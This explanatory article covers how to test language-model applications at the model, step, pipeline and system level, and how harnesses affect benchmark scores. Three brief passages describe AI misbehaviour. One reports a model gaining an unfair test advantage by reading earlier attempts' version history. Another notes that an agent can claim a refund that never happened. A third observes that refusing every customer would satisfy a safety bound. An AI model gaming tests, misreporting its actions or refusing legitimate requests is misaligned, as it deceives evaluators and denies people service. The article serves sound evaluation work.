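# Testing the Parts or the Whole: Choosing What to Evaluate in Software Built on Language Models

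## What are the parts of an LLM application, and which can be tested separately?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Businesses usually give customers an application built around a model rather than the model alone. In the application, ordinary code collects a request, adds instructions and documents, sends the result to the model, checks the reply and sometimes acts on it. Testing an application means running all or part of it on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Developers can test the model by itself, a single step, or everything together. A test result describes only what was run, so each choice supports a different claim.

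A customer might tell an online shop's refund assistant that a kettle arrived cracked and ask for the money back. The assistant first classifies the message as a refund request rather than, say, a delivery question. It retrieves the shop's policy on damaged goods, then drafts a decision with an amount and an explanation for the customer. It checks the draft against fixed rules, one of which sends any refund above $100 to a member of staff. Finally, it calls a payment tool, the code that moves the money. Classification and drafting use a language model; in the simplest version, the other steps are ordinary code. Each step is a component, a part with its own inputs and outputs, and the connected steps form a pipeline.

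### Where behaviour is predictable

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides LLM applications into three layers. The system shell is the conventional software around the model, including interfaces, input and output processing, tool calls, retries and timeouts. Prompt orchestration assembles the prompt, which is the text sent to the model, from the user's message, the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and earlier conversation. It also controls which step runs next. The inference core consists of the model, the service that runs it, the method for choosing each next word and the built-in safety mechanisms.

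In the refund assistant, the payment tool and the $100 rule belong to the shell. The rule is deterministic, so the same draft always gets the same result and each case needs testing only once. The inference core is probabilistic. Developers usually let it choose words with some randomness, so the same complaint about the kettle can produce a differently worded draft on another day, and occasionally a different decision. Orchestration sits between the two. A developer can test the code that pastes the policy passage into the prompt as they would any other code, but whether the finished prompt leads to good drafts depends on the model. According to Ma and colleagues, predictability falls from shell to core, while the cost and difficulty of testing rise.

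A deterministic component can still be wrong, like a retriever that returns the exchange policy every time a customer asks about a broken kettle. Switching off the model's randomness would not make the core behave like the shell, because small rewordings of a request can still change the answer, and customers keep finding new wordings.

A single step can also use several layers. Drafting uses all of them: shell code cleans up the customer's message, orchestration builds the prompt, the core writes the draft, and more shell code extracts the amount. A fault can start in one layer and appear in another. Suppose the shell drops the decimal point from $18.50. Orchestration then copies $1850 into the prompt, and the model drafts a sensible reply about the wrong amount. Ma and colleagues argue that many faults in practice arise as data passes between layers, though their paper is conceptual and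 doesn't count them.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) divides applications differently, separating guardrails, orchestration and the surrounding application. Under that division, the $100 rule is no longer part of the shell and is grouped under guardrails with the other limits on what the assistant may accept or do. This makes sense when an auditor will want evidence about those limits in particular.

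### Isolating a part

Software engineers have long tested at several levels. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) defines unit testing as testing the smallest parts that a tester can run independently, such as a single function. Integration testing combines parts that passed on their own to find faults in how they fit together. System testing runs the complete product. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) syllabus, summarised in ASTQB's *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types*, lists five levels because it separates integration among components from integration with other systems and adds acceptance testing, which checks whether the product meets its customer's needs. For the refund assistant, a unit test might feed a draft for $100.01 to the limit rule. An integration test might check that the classifier's label leads the retriever to the right section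 of the policy, and a system test would send a customer's message through all five steps.

A component, in the glossary that accompanies ISTQB's *Release Notes* (2021), is "a part of a system that can be tested in isolation". Isolation takes work. The drafting step cannot run without a policy passage, so a tester who wants to leave out the retriever has to supply the passage some other way. The usual answer is a test double, a stand-in with the same interface as the real component. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, takes the name from film stunt doubles and distinguishes several kinds:

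- A stub feeds prepared inputs to the part under test. A stub retriever could always return the passage on damaged goods, or return an error so that the tester can see how drafting copes.
- A spy records the calls that it receives, for example a request to pay $18.50.
- A mock checks those calls against expectations set in advance.
- A fake is a simpler working version, such as a payment service that keeps a ledger in memory and moves no money.

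A test double can replace the model too. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, does this with a scripted object. (An agent is an application in which the model chooses the next action.) In the paper's introductory example, a user asks for events in Munich next week. The scripted reply requests the event-search tool, and the test checks that the tool received the right city and date. Such tests run almost instantly, incur no model fees and give the same result each time. For a prototype that assists drivers, the team scripted the opening turns of a conversation and then switched to the real model, so they could start a test from a situation they chose. They report diagnosing failures faster, but this is a qualitative observation; they did not measure development with and without the method.

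When a test scripts the model's reply, a pass shows that the surrounding code handles that reply properly, but gives no evidence that the model would ever produce it. Long before language models, Meszaros warned that a test with doubles runs a different configuration from the one in production, and that a tester who replaces the very part in question ends up testing the wrong software. He therefore advised keeping at least one test without doubles. In the driver prototype, test coverage, the share of the code that the tests executed, was 96%, for code of only 136 statements. But much of what can go wrong in a conversation with a driver lies in the model's replies, which coverage does not measure.

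### Five possible units of test

The unit of test is the thing whose behaviour a result describes. The refund assistant offers five candidates.

| Unit | What the tester holds fixed | What a test double replaces | What reaches the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model version, settings, the benchmark's own questions | Nothing; the rest of the assistant is absent | The model's answers to general questions |
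| Prompted call (drafting) | Prompt, model version, settings, context format | Classifier and retriever, by a prepared label and policy passage | The raw text of the draft |
| Single step (drafting) | All of the above, plus the code that builds the prompt and reads the reply | The neighbouring steps | The extracted decision, amount and message |
| Pipeline | Versions of all five steps, the policy database, the starting state of the shop's records | The payment service and usually the customer | The final message, the payment request, the record of the run |
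| Whole system | The release; customers, data and outside services vary | Nothing | Actual payments, logs, complaints, later audits |

The difference between a prompted call and a step is easy to overlook. If the model writes "eighteen dollars fifty", a person grading the call will accept it, but the step will fail if the code that reads the reply expects digits. Some steps, such as the payment tool, contain no model.

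"Model" is the hardest of the five terms to define precisely. Even a model reached directly through its provider comes with the provider's serving software and safety mechanisms. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "model testing" in its ARIA pilot evaluation to mean running a preset list of prompts on a complete application, which is a pipeline test by the table's definitions.

Agents are harder to test in parts because their results depend heavily on the harness, the code that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and model together. In its example, the company's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks for agents. The same model scored 95% after a researcher corrected faults in the grading and the tasks and moved to a less restrictive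 harness. The 42% therefore did not measure the model alone, and because the guide does not divide the gain among the changes, it is hard to say how much the harness affected that score. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* says that the harness needs its own unit and integration tests, like standard software.

Tests before release rarely cover the whole system. Developers commonly have a second language model play the customer, and a payment service in a test environment moves no real money. Such a test can be realistic and run the pipeline end to end, but test doubles replace the customer and the live payment service. Evidence about the whole system comes mostly from real use. Anthropic notes that developers can observe real behaviour there, but have no prepared correct answers to grade it against.

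Data left over from earlier runs also has to be held fixed. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous attempts. Leftover data could also put the assistant at a disadvantage, for example if a refund record from one run made the next customer's honest claim look like a duplicate.

### Judging the output

A grader is the rule, person or model that decides whether an output is acceptable. In a conventional unit test, the grader is an assertion that compares the expected value with the actual one. This works for the $100 rule but not for the draft, because "We have refunded $18.50 for your damaged kettle" and "Sorry about the kettle! Your $18.50 is on its way" are both acceptable, and an exact match accepts at most one of them. Exact matching can also fail on numbers. One of the CORE-Bench faults was a grader that marked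 down 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991…

Ma and colleagues suggest replacing the assertion with a score from another language model, a measure of similarity in meaning, or a comparison among several candidate answers. All of these have drawbacks. A grading model can be biased or inconsistent. With a similarity measure, someone has to choose a threshold, and "Your refund is approved" and "Your refund is not approved" may well score as similar. Human graders are the usual reference for checking automated ones, but they are slow and expensive.

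It is often better to grade something other than the prose. When a driver asks the BMW prototype to update a phone number, Kohl and colleagues' test checks that the agent called the update tool with the new number. The tester can translate the request into another language without changing the assertion. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that combines code checks with a model's judgment. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was at most 100 and that the database lists it as processed. A model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and based its response on the retrieved policy. The database check matters most, because an agent can report a refund that never took place.

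Practitioners disagree about grading the trajectory, the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and state changes in a run. Anthropic found tests that require a particular sequence of tool calls too brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes the test's designer did not foresee. Kohl and colleagues do check the sequence for an agent that diagnoses cloud failures. The agent must look at the system's architecture before the error logs, because similar errors occur across many services and the logs alone can suggest the wrong cause. The two positions are compatible if tests check the sequence only where it is part of the requirement. For example, the refund assistant must verify identity before it pays, but it can look up the customer's order and the refund policy in either sequence.

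Whichever grader is used, a single pass is weak evidence that a probabilistic unit is reliable, so a tester can only report how often it passes over repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), if the attempts are independent.

### The elements of a guarantee

A rate becomes a guarantee once the tester attaches it to a definite claim. That takes five elements:

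1. The unit, with its version.
2. The property that the unit is supposed to have.
3. The inputs that the claim covers, ideally the operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs met in use with their probabilities.
4. A bound on the failure rate.
5. A confidence level. At 95%, the method of calculating the bound gives one that is too low at most one time in twenty.

Published results often leave some of this out. NIST, in announcing its publication AI 800-3, lists implicit assumptions, confusion between different notions of performance and poorly quantified uncertainty among the common faults of benchmark reports. The inputs are easy to neglect. According to ExecutiveGov, the publication distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two can differ. An assistant's results on 500 saved requests therefore describe only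 those requests unless the tester gives a reason to extend them to others.

Here is a guarantee for the drafting step, with invented figures:

> The drafting step uses code version 12, prompt version 7, and a named model version and settings. Given a correctly classified refund request and the policy passage that applies to it, the step writes a draft whose decision and amount agree with that passage. For requests in the mix that the shop received in October, the failure rate is at most 2%, with 95% confidence.

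And one for the whole assistant:

> This claim is about release 3.1 of the refund assistant, as deployed with its customers, policy database and payment service. The assistant pays a refund that the shop's current policy forbids on at most 0.1% of messages. The rate covers all customer messages, in the October mix, and is stated with 95% confidence.

The drafting guarantee can hold while the assistant's fails. The retriever may fetch last year's policy, which the draft then follows, or the payment tool may time out, try again and pay twice. Conversely, if the model too often drafts refunds of $140 where the policy allows $40, the drafting step breaks its bound, but the $100 rule sends those drafts to staff and the assistant makes no improper payment. An assistant that refused every customer would also satisfy the assistant's guarantee, so the shop needs another guarantee, with its own bound,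 for refunds that the policy allows but the assistant denies.

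## Does a component that passed its tests stay reliable inside a larger system?

The drafting guarantee above holds only for requests that are correctly classified and come with the right policy passage. In the running assistant, those inputs come from the classifier and the retriever. A component's test results apply inside a larger program only to the extent that the test inputs resemble the inputs the program sends it. Software engineers worked out much of the theory behind this long before language models.

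### Weyuker's two axioms

In 1986 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed a set of axioms for test adequacy criteria, the rules testers use to decide whether a program has been tested enough. Under statement coverage, for example, a set of tests is adequate if together the tests run every statement that can run. Two of the axioms concern programs made of parts. The notation A(T, P) means "test set T is adequate for program P".

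Under the axiom of antidecomposition, adequate testing of a program can leave one of its components inadequately tested. There exist a program P, a component Q of P and a test set T such that

A(T, P) holds, but A(T_Q, Q) does not,

where T_Q is the set of values that reach Q when P runs on T. The lecture notes *Properties of Criteria* illustrate this with a program that uses a general sorting routine on two numbers:

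```
read x, y
A = [x, y]
sort(A)
print A
```

A few pairs of numbers test this program well. But its sorting routine accepts lists of any length, and these tests only use lists of two. A developer who reuses the routine to sort 500 orders has no evidence that it works on them.

Anticomposition runs the other way: adequate tests of the parts can be inadequate for the combination. Let P;Q mean "run P, then Q", and let P(T) be the values that P passes on when it runs on T. There exist P, Q and T such that

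A(T, P) and A(P(T), Q) hold, but A(T, P;Q) does not.

Suppose two pieces of code make deductions from a $15 refund, one for an opened box and one for a prepaid return label:

```
P:  if opened then refund = refund - 10
Q:  if label  then refund = refund - 8
```

Path coverage requires a test for every route through the code. In one test, the customer opened the box and didn't use the label, and the refund is $5. In another, the customer used the label and didn't open the box, and the refund is $7. Together the tests take both routes through P and both through Q, but only two of the four routes through the combined program. On one of the untested routes, a customer who opened the box and used the label gets a refund of minus $3.

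These two tests would have satisfied statement coverage for the combined program, since they run every statement. *Properties of Criteria* treats the axiom as a reason to reject criteria that ignore how parts interact. Stricter criteria require many more tests, though, because the number of routes multiplies with each step. Five steps with three routes each give 243 routes through the full sequence.

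### Counting only the inputs that the program sends

Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, accepts both axioms as true but finds them of limited use. Each means only that the inference fails for some program. They describe the worst case, so a tester can't use them to tell whether a particular program is an example of it. Rosenblum also objects that the axioms treat a component as a run of consecutive statements, which fits modular software badly, and that they cover only complete adequacy, which testers rarely reach.

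Rosenblum proposes judging a component's tests against the inputs that the larger program, P, can actually send to it, which he calls the relevant inputs. Suppose a criterion C divides a component's possible inputs into classes and requires a test from each. A test set is C-adequate if it meets this requirement, and C-adequate-for-P if it includes at least one relevant input from every class that contains any. A test set can be C-adequate without being C-adequate-for-P (Theorem 1), and the reverse is also possible (Theorem 2).

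Both can happen in the refund assistant's code for extracting the amount from a draft. Suppose C requires one test with the amount in digits and one with the amount in words. The developer tries "$18.50" and "eighteen dollars fifty", so the tests are C-adequate. But the prompt specifies the format "18.50 USD", and the model always uses it. All the relevant inputs have that form, and the developer has tested none of them (Theorem 1). A single test with "18.50 USD" would be C-adequate-for-P but not C-adequate, because it leaves out amounts in words, which the assistant never sends (Theorem 2).

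Rosenblum's objection to the axioms also applies to these theorems, because they too are existence claims that he proves with constructed examples. The definitions are more useful because a tester can apply them to an actual program and calculate what percentage of the relevant classes the tests reached. A companion definition, C-adequate-on-M, applies to integration tests. Tests of the whole program meet it if they drive component M through every relevant class.

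Suppliers can't foresee every program that will use their component, and each new one may call for more tests. Rosenblum notes that installing a new version of one component can make earlier testing of the others inadequate, sometimes without their testers knowing. An upstream language model adds a further difficulty, because nobody can tell from its weights that it will always write "18.50 USD", whereas a developer can often tell from ordinary code which values it may pass on. Thorough testing of a component on its own is still useful. Rosenblum cites experiments in which high coverage helped to find faults, and he allows that it may do so regardless of where the component is used. He left measuring how much the surrounding program matters to later studies.

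### A data sheet for software

Adequacy concerns whether testing was thorough, and a thoroughly tested component can still fail often. Estimating its failure rate also requires the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, by Hamlet, Mason and Woit, starts by comparing software components with mechanical parts. A handbook can list a mechanical part's life expectancy, and the figure holds for any use within a tolerance range, but the reliability of software depends heavily on which inputs it receives. A developer has to test a component on some profile, and its profile will differ in each system that includes it.

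Their solution is to leave the profile blank. The developer divides the component's inputs into classes, tests each class at random and publishes a failure rate f_i for each. A system designer who knows the share h_i of inputs that will fall into each class then calculates the reliability:

R = Σ h_i (1 − f_i)

The designer also needs to know what the component will send to the next one. If p_ij is the fraction of inputs in class i for which the output falls into class j of the next component, then the next component receives class j with probability

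k_j = Σ h_i p_ij

The designer can estimate these fractions by running the component on sampled inputs. The designer starts with the profile of the system's users and follows it from one component to the next this way.

In the paper's worked example, component A computes √|x − 13| and passes the result to component B. A fails on 1% of negative inputs, never on zero, and on 0.1% of positive inputs. Its inputs are 30% negative, 10% zero and 60% positive, so

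R_A = 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.999 ≈ 0.996

To find what B receives, the designer runs A on 1,000 sampled negative values and 1,000 sampled positive ones. About 85% of the negative inputs and 83.6% of the positive ones produce outputs above 100, and zero never does. B therefore receives a number above 100 with probability 0.3 × 0.850 + 0.6 × 0.836 ≈ 0.757. The same method gives the probabilities for B's other input classes.

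| B's input | Share of what A sends | B's failure rate | Contribution to B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | 10.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 to 100 | 14.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Over 100 | 75.7% | 2% | 1.5% |

B's reliability when it runs after A is therefore about 0.985. If the two components fail independently, the reliability of the sequence is 0.996 × 0.985 ≈ 0.981. The printed figures are lower (0.896 for A and 0.883 for the sequence) because the calculation mistakenly uses a failure rate of 1 for the input zero, where the data sheet has 0.

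If B's developer had weighted the four classes equally, B would have scored 97%. B does better after A because A never sends it the numbers it handles worst. After a different component, B could do far worse. Hamlet and colleagues observe that a sequence can magnify the second component's failures to any degree, because the first may send it mostly inputs on which it fails.

To apply the theory, a developer needs a reliable way to recognise a failure, which the paper assumes a formal specification will supply. The theory also treats all inputs within a class as equally likely, because better information is lacking. For loops, the designer must repeat the calculation until the share of inputs still in the loop is negligible, which would be laborious for an agent that may call its tools dozens of times. As evidence, the paper mentions one preliminary experiment, on the Unix search program grep,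 with promising results.

### The same drafting step behind a new retriever

A data sheet for the refund assistant's drafting step might group inputs by whether the retriever supplies a short context, a long one, or one with conflicting passages, such as this year's and last year's policies on damaged goods. In this invented example, the shop replaces its retriever with one that fetches more passages for each request.

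| Context | Failure rate | Share with old retriever | Share with new retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 80% | 40% |
| Long | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Conflicting | 20% | 5% | 30% |

With the old retriever, the reliability of the step is

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 97.6%

and with the new one it is

0.40 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 92.4%

The drafting step has the same prompt, model and code as before, and the same failure rate on each kind of context. But it now fails on 760 of 10,000 requests, up from 240, and 600 of the 760 failures involve conflicting contexts. If the shop reran its saved drafting tests after the change, they would still pass 97.6% of the time, because the saved contexts came from the old retriever.

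The new retriever may still be the right choice. If the old one missed the applicable policy in 10% of requests, the new one misses it in only 2%, and drafting always fails without that policy, the combined success rate of the two steps rises from about 87.8% to 90.6%. The shop would still have good reason to work on conflicting passages.

With a data sheet, the shop can predict the drop without grading any drafts. It sorts a sample of contexts from the new retriever into the three classes and recalculates the overall failure rate. This works only if the failure rate within each class stays the same, and it may not. For example, the conflicts in the original tests may have been small discrepancies over dates, while the new retriever returns policies that contradict each other on who gets a refund. The shop would still be prudent to grade some new drafts from each class.

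A shop might also want protection against changes it hasn't foreseen. As a crude bound, the step is at least as reliable as it is on the worst of these three kinds of context, 80%, whatever their mix. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), derives a finer bound for conventional programs. If a program starts with N faults and its developers fix each one as soon as it causes a failure, then after T tests the chance of failure on the next run is below N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With 10 faults and 10,000 tests, that is 0.037%. This bound holds only while the profile stays the same, so Bishop rescales it by how much more often each part of the code will run in the new use.

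In his example, a program has a common opening section and two branches, all of the same length. Testing sends 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other, but users split evenly between them. The rarely tested branch therefore runs 50 times as often as it did in testing, and the bound on the failure rate rises about 17-fold, from 0.037% to 0.63% in the case above. If the tests had split evenly and users had split 99 to 1, the bound would not have risen.

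Bishop's formula does not apply to a language model, because it assumes that each fault sits in one stretch of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that stretch runs. A model runs largely the same code for every prompt. His advice on rare inputs still applies. If the shop draws 1,000 drafting tests from its old mix, only about 50 will have conflicting contexts. If it tests the three classes equally, about 333 will, and it can use Hamlet's formula afterwards to restore the true proportions.

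### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had taken it almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One of its functions was useful only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4 had, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. Its backup, which ran identical software, had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and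 swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position.

The inertial unit had been rigorously tested, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required. But nobody had tested it on Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of its specification. Simulations of the complete flight might have caught the fault, but they replaced both inertial units with software stand-ins. The Inquiry Board accepts such stand-ins only after a careful check that earlier tests have fully covered the part they replace. It concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

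In Hamlet's terms, the new rocket shifted nearly all the weight in the component's profile to a class of inputs that the old profile had never included and on which the component was certain to fail. The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to have its operating limits declared. A data sheet listing failure rates by class of input would have served that purpose, but only if high horizontal velocity had been one of the classes.

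### How far unit tests can replace system tests

Hamlet and colleagues give a reason to doubt that even a perfect calculation would save much work, although it would let a designer test components once and never test the system. To trace a profile through a sequence, a tool has to run each component on sampled inputs and pass the outputs to the next component, which is most of the work of running a small random test of the system. They suggest it may be worth finishing the run and checking the final results as well, partly to confirm that the data sheets are roughly right.

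Hamlet's later experiments, in *Subdomain testing of units and systems with state* (2006), added state, which the original theory left out. State is whatever a component remembers between calls. The experiments support the view that components should be independent of one another and store any lasting state privately, and that developers should test them extensively. The paper also proposes a new kind of system testing that uses unit-test results. Unit tests can therefore replace some system testing when components are independent and their state is private, but many applications don't meet those conditions.

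The refund assistant is a doubtful case. Its payment tool writes to the shop's refund records, and the drafting step may read those records to see whether a customer has claimed before. The same message about a cracked kettle can then deserve a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. A data sheet for the drafting step would need classes for combinations of message and record, and each class's share would depend on the payment tool's earlier actions. Conversation memory has the same effect, because the model's earlier replies become part of its later inputs.

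### Why language models make this harder

Hamlet's method requires input classes that someone can define, count and test. For a function of one integer, a tester could start with negative, zero and positive. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists what a profile for a language model might have to cover, which includes combinations of users' intentions, languages, expertise and histories, types of document and retrieval conditions. Even five features with four values each give 1,024 classes. A tester needs 299 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one class is at most 1%, or about 306,000 for all the classes. Records of real use can reduce the work by showing which combinations are common, but important groups of tasks may be rare in those records, and user feedback may come from a small, unrepresentative group.

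Reliability depends a good deal on the mix of inputs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies operational profiles to language models, on the grounds that benchmarks mainly compare and rank models on fixed datasets. In its evaluation, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. By Hamlet's formula, a user who sends four questions of the first kind for every one of the second gets 83.8% reliability, while a user with the reverse ratio gets 62.3%. The profiles in that evaluation were also illustrations, since nobody had measured how often real users ask each kind of question.

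A tester can get a short, manageable list of classes by starting from the tools that an application can call. *TAI3* (2025), which tests whether agents interpret their users correctly, uses a language model to divide the possible values of each tool parameter into valid, invalid and underspecified. For the payment tool's amount, "$18.50" would be valid, "minus five dollars" invalid and "some of my money back" underspecified. This method works best where a request ends in a tool call with definite parameters. It would not separate short contexts from conflicting ones, the difference that mattered most to the drafting step.

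Even with good classes, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure. Hamlet and colleagues could assume a formal specification that defines this, but the closest thing a drafting step has is usually a prompt. Suppose the prompt tells the model to "be generous with loyal customers". One grader might accept a full refund on a kettle that is two days past the returns deadline, while another might mark it as a policy violation. The failure rate on the data sheet then depends on who did the grading. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, argue that the ambiguity of natural language makes it hard to build modular, reliable systems from language models, because engineers can't safely combine or replace parts without a precise description of what each should do. They count structured outputs, which hold a model's reply to a fixed format, as progress. A format can require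 the draft to include a decision, an amount and a message, but it can't ensure that the amount follows from the policy.

A data sheet would also be valid for only one configuration. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) observes that conventional testing usually treats the system as fixed, but that small variations in a language model's configuration can change its behaviour significantly. It therefore recommends designing tests to include these variations deliberately. For the drafting step, this could mean measuring the failure rates again after changing the model version or the setting that controls randomness.

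Some researchers have begun to adapt adequacy criteria to prompts. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes using a language model to judge which requirements in a prompt have matching test cases. This is like statement coverage, with requirements in place of statements, and it lets a tester see, for example, that no test concerns loyal customers. But Rosenblum's first theorem also applies here. A test that pairs a loyal customer's request with a short, clear policy passage would cover the requirement, even if the retriever usually supplies two conflicting passages for such requests.

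## What does testing the model alone show about an application?

A shop that needs a model for its refund assistant will usually start with published benchmark scores, which are free and cover many models. But the benchmark questions aren't about refund requests, and a failure rate measured on one mix of inputs may not hold for another. The scores can also depend on the code used to run the benchmark, because nobody can run a model without some code around it.

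### What a benchmark holds fixed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. For each problem, the benchmark fixes the text of the report, a snapshot of the project's code and the tests that decide whether a repair works. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed runs by six models on it. All six worked in mini-SWE-agent, a small harness with a short standard prompt and a single tool, the command line. Scores ranged from 60.0% for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to 74.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Since almost everything else was the same, it is reasonable to credit the difference to the models. (Some of the runs used slightly different releases of the harness.)

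A fixed harness makes the comparison fair, but the harness still affects every score. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), besides building the prompts and running the tools, the harness handles malformed replies, shortens a history that has grown too long and determines when the agent stops. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That 9.5-point gap is more than double the 2 to 4 points that, according to the paper, researchers often report as a meaningful advance in models.

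Even a simple quiz needs a small harness, the code that puts each question into a prompt and finds the answer in the reply. A "model score" therefore always depends on both the model and the harness used to test it.

### How much the harness matters

Researchers can measure the harness's influence by running several models in several harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which does this for medical tasks, divides the variation in scores into four parts. A model's effect is its average score across harnesses minus the overall average. A harness's effect is its average across models minus the overall average. The interaction captures whether a harness suits some models better than others, and the last part is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair. If SS stands for the sum of squares of each part, the share of variation due to the harness is

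(SS_harness + SS_interaction) / SS_total

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from a folder of conflicting files. Each model attempted each task nine times in each harness, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. With one pair left out, that made 53,100 runs. These are the pass rates, in percent, for six of the models:

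| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Carbon | Muse Wonder Full | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 48.7 | 20.3 |
| Pi | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 19.7 |
| Hermes | 64.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 44.6 | 17.3 |
| Codex | 64.7 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 49.4 | 21.3 |
| Claude Code | 55.4 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 15.1 |
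| Mean | 62.5 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 47.4 | 18.8 |

Mean pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across all the models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across the harnesses. The formula gives a harness share of about 4% when applied to the published pass rates of the 11 models that ran in every harness. Nearly all of that share is interaction, meaning that a harness's effect depends on the model, along with some chance variation that can't be separated out using the published rates. For example, Claude Code had the lowest mean of the five harnesses but was the best harness for five of the 12 models.

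The harness's share depends heavily on which models are compared. Including weak models like GPT-6 Luna spreads the scores out and makes the harness look unimportant. For a team choosing among the four models with the highest mean scores, the same calculation puts the harness's share at about 85%. The best of those four also depends on the harness. GPT-6.1 Sol scores highest in OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra in Pi and Codex, and Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes and Claude Code.

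Several OpenClaw maintainers co-wrote the study, and OpenClaw had the highest mean score among the harnesses, but it led Pi by only 0.01 points. A more serious concern is that GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reaches a similar result with eight models, four harnesses and a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. But three-quarters of the variance in scores came from differences between benchmarks, so the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of model or harness.

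Other studies find much larger harness effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites swings of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in different harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers under a written policy, much as the refund assistant does. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 retail tasks with ordinary tool calling and six with ReAct, a setting that has the model write out its reasoning before each action. Fifteen tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect. Even if exactly four results changed, all for the worse, a split that one-sided in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. But ReAct came last with all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

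Differences in harness quality probably explain some of the disagreement. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 frameworks, or toolkits for building agents, on three sets of reasoning questions. Twelve of them averaged between 74.6% and 75.9%. The others did worse, mainly because of how they managed memory, retries and context. One had not finished a set of questions after 11 days because its context kept growing, and another spent $1,434 in a day on retries after it failed to extract answers. The choice among sound harnesses may therefore matter little on short questions, but a faulty harness can ruin any model's results. ShellBench used released harnesses with their default tools, so a team that writes its own has less reason to expect such small differences.

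A stronger model may not protect the shop from differences between harnesses either. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less from one harness to another when the measure was the number of tasks with a score of at least 0.8 (a rank correlation of −0.73), but this relationship almost disappeared when only full marks counted (+0.16). Counting only full marks is the better guide for refunds, because a refund of nearly the right amount is still wrong.

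### The same model through two interfaces

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a dispute arose over whether testers had tested the same thing that voters use. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots, which Gardner (2026) describes in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them, word for word, about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting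 questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

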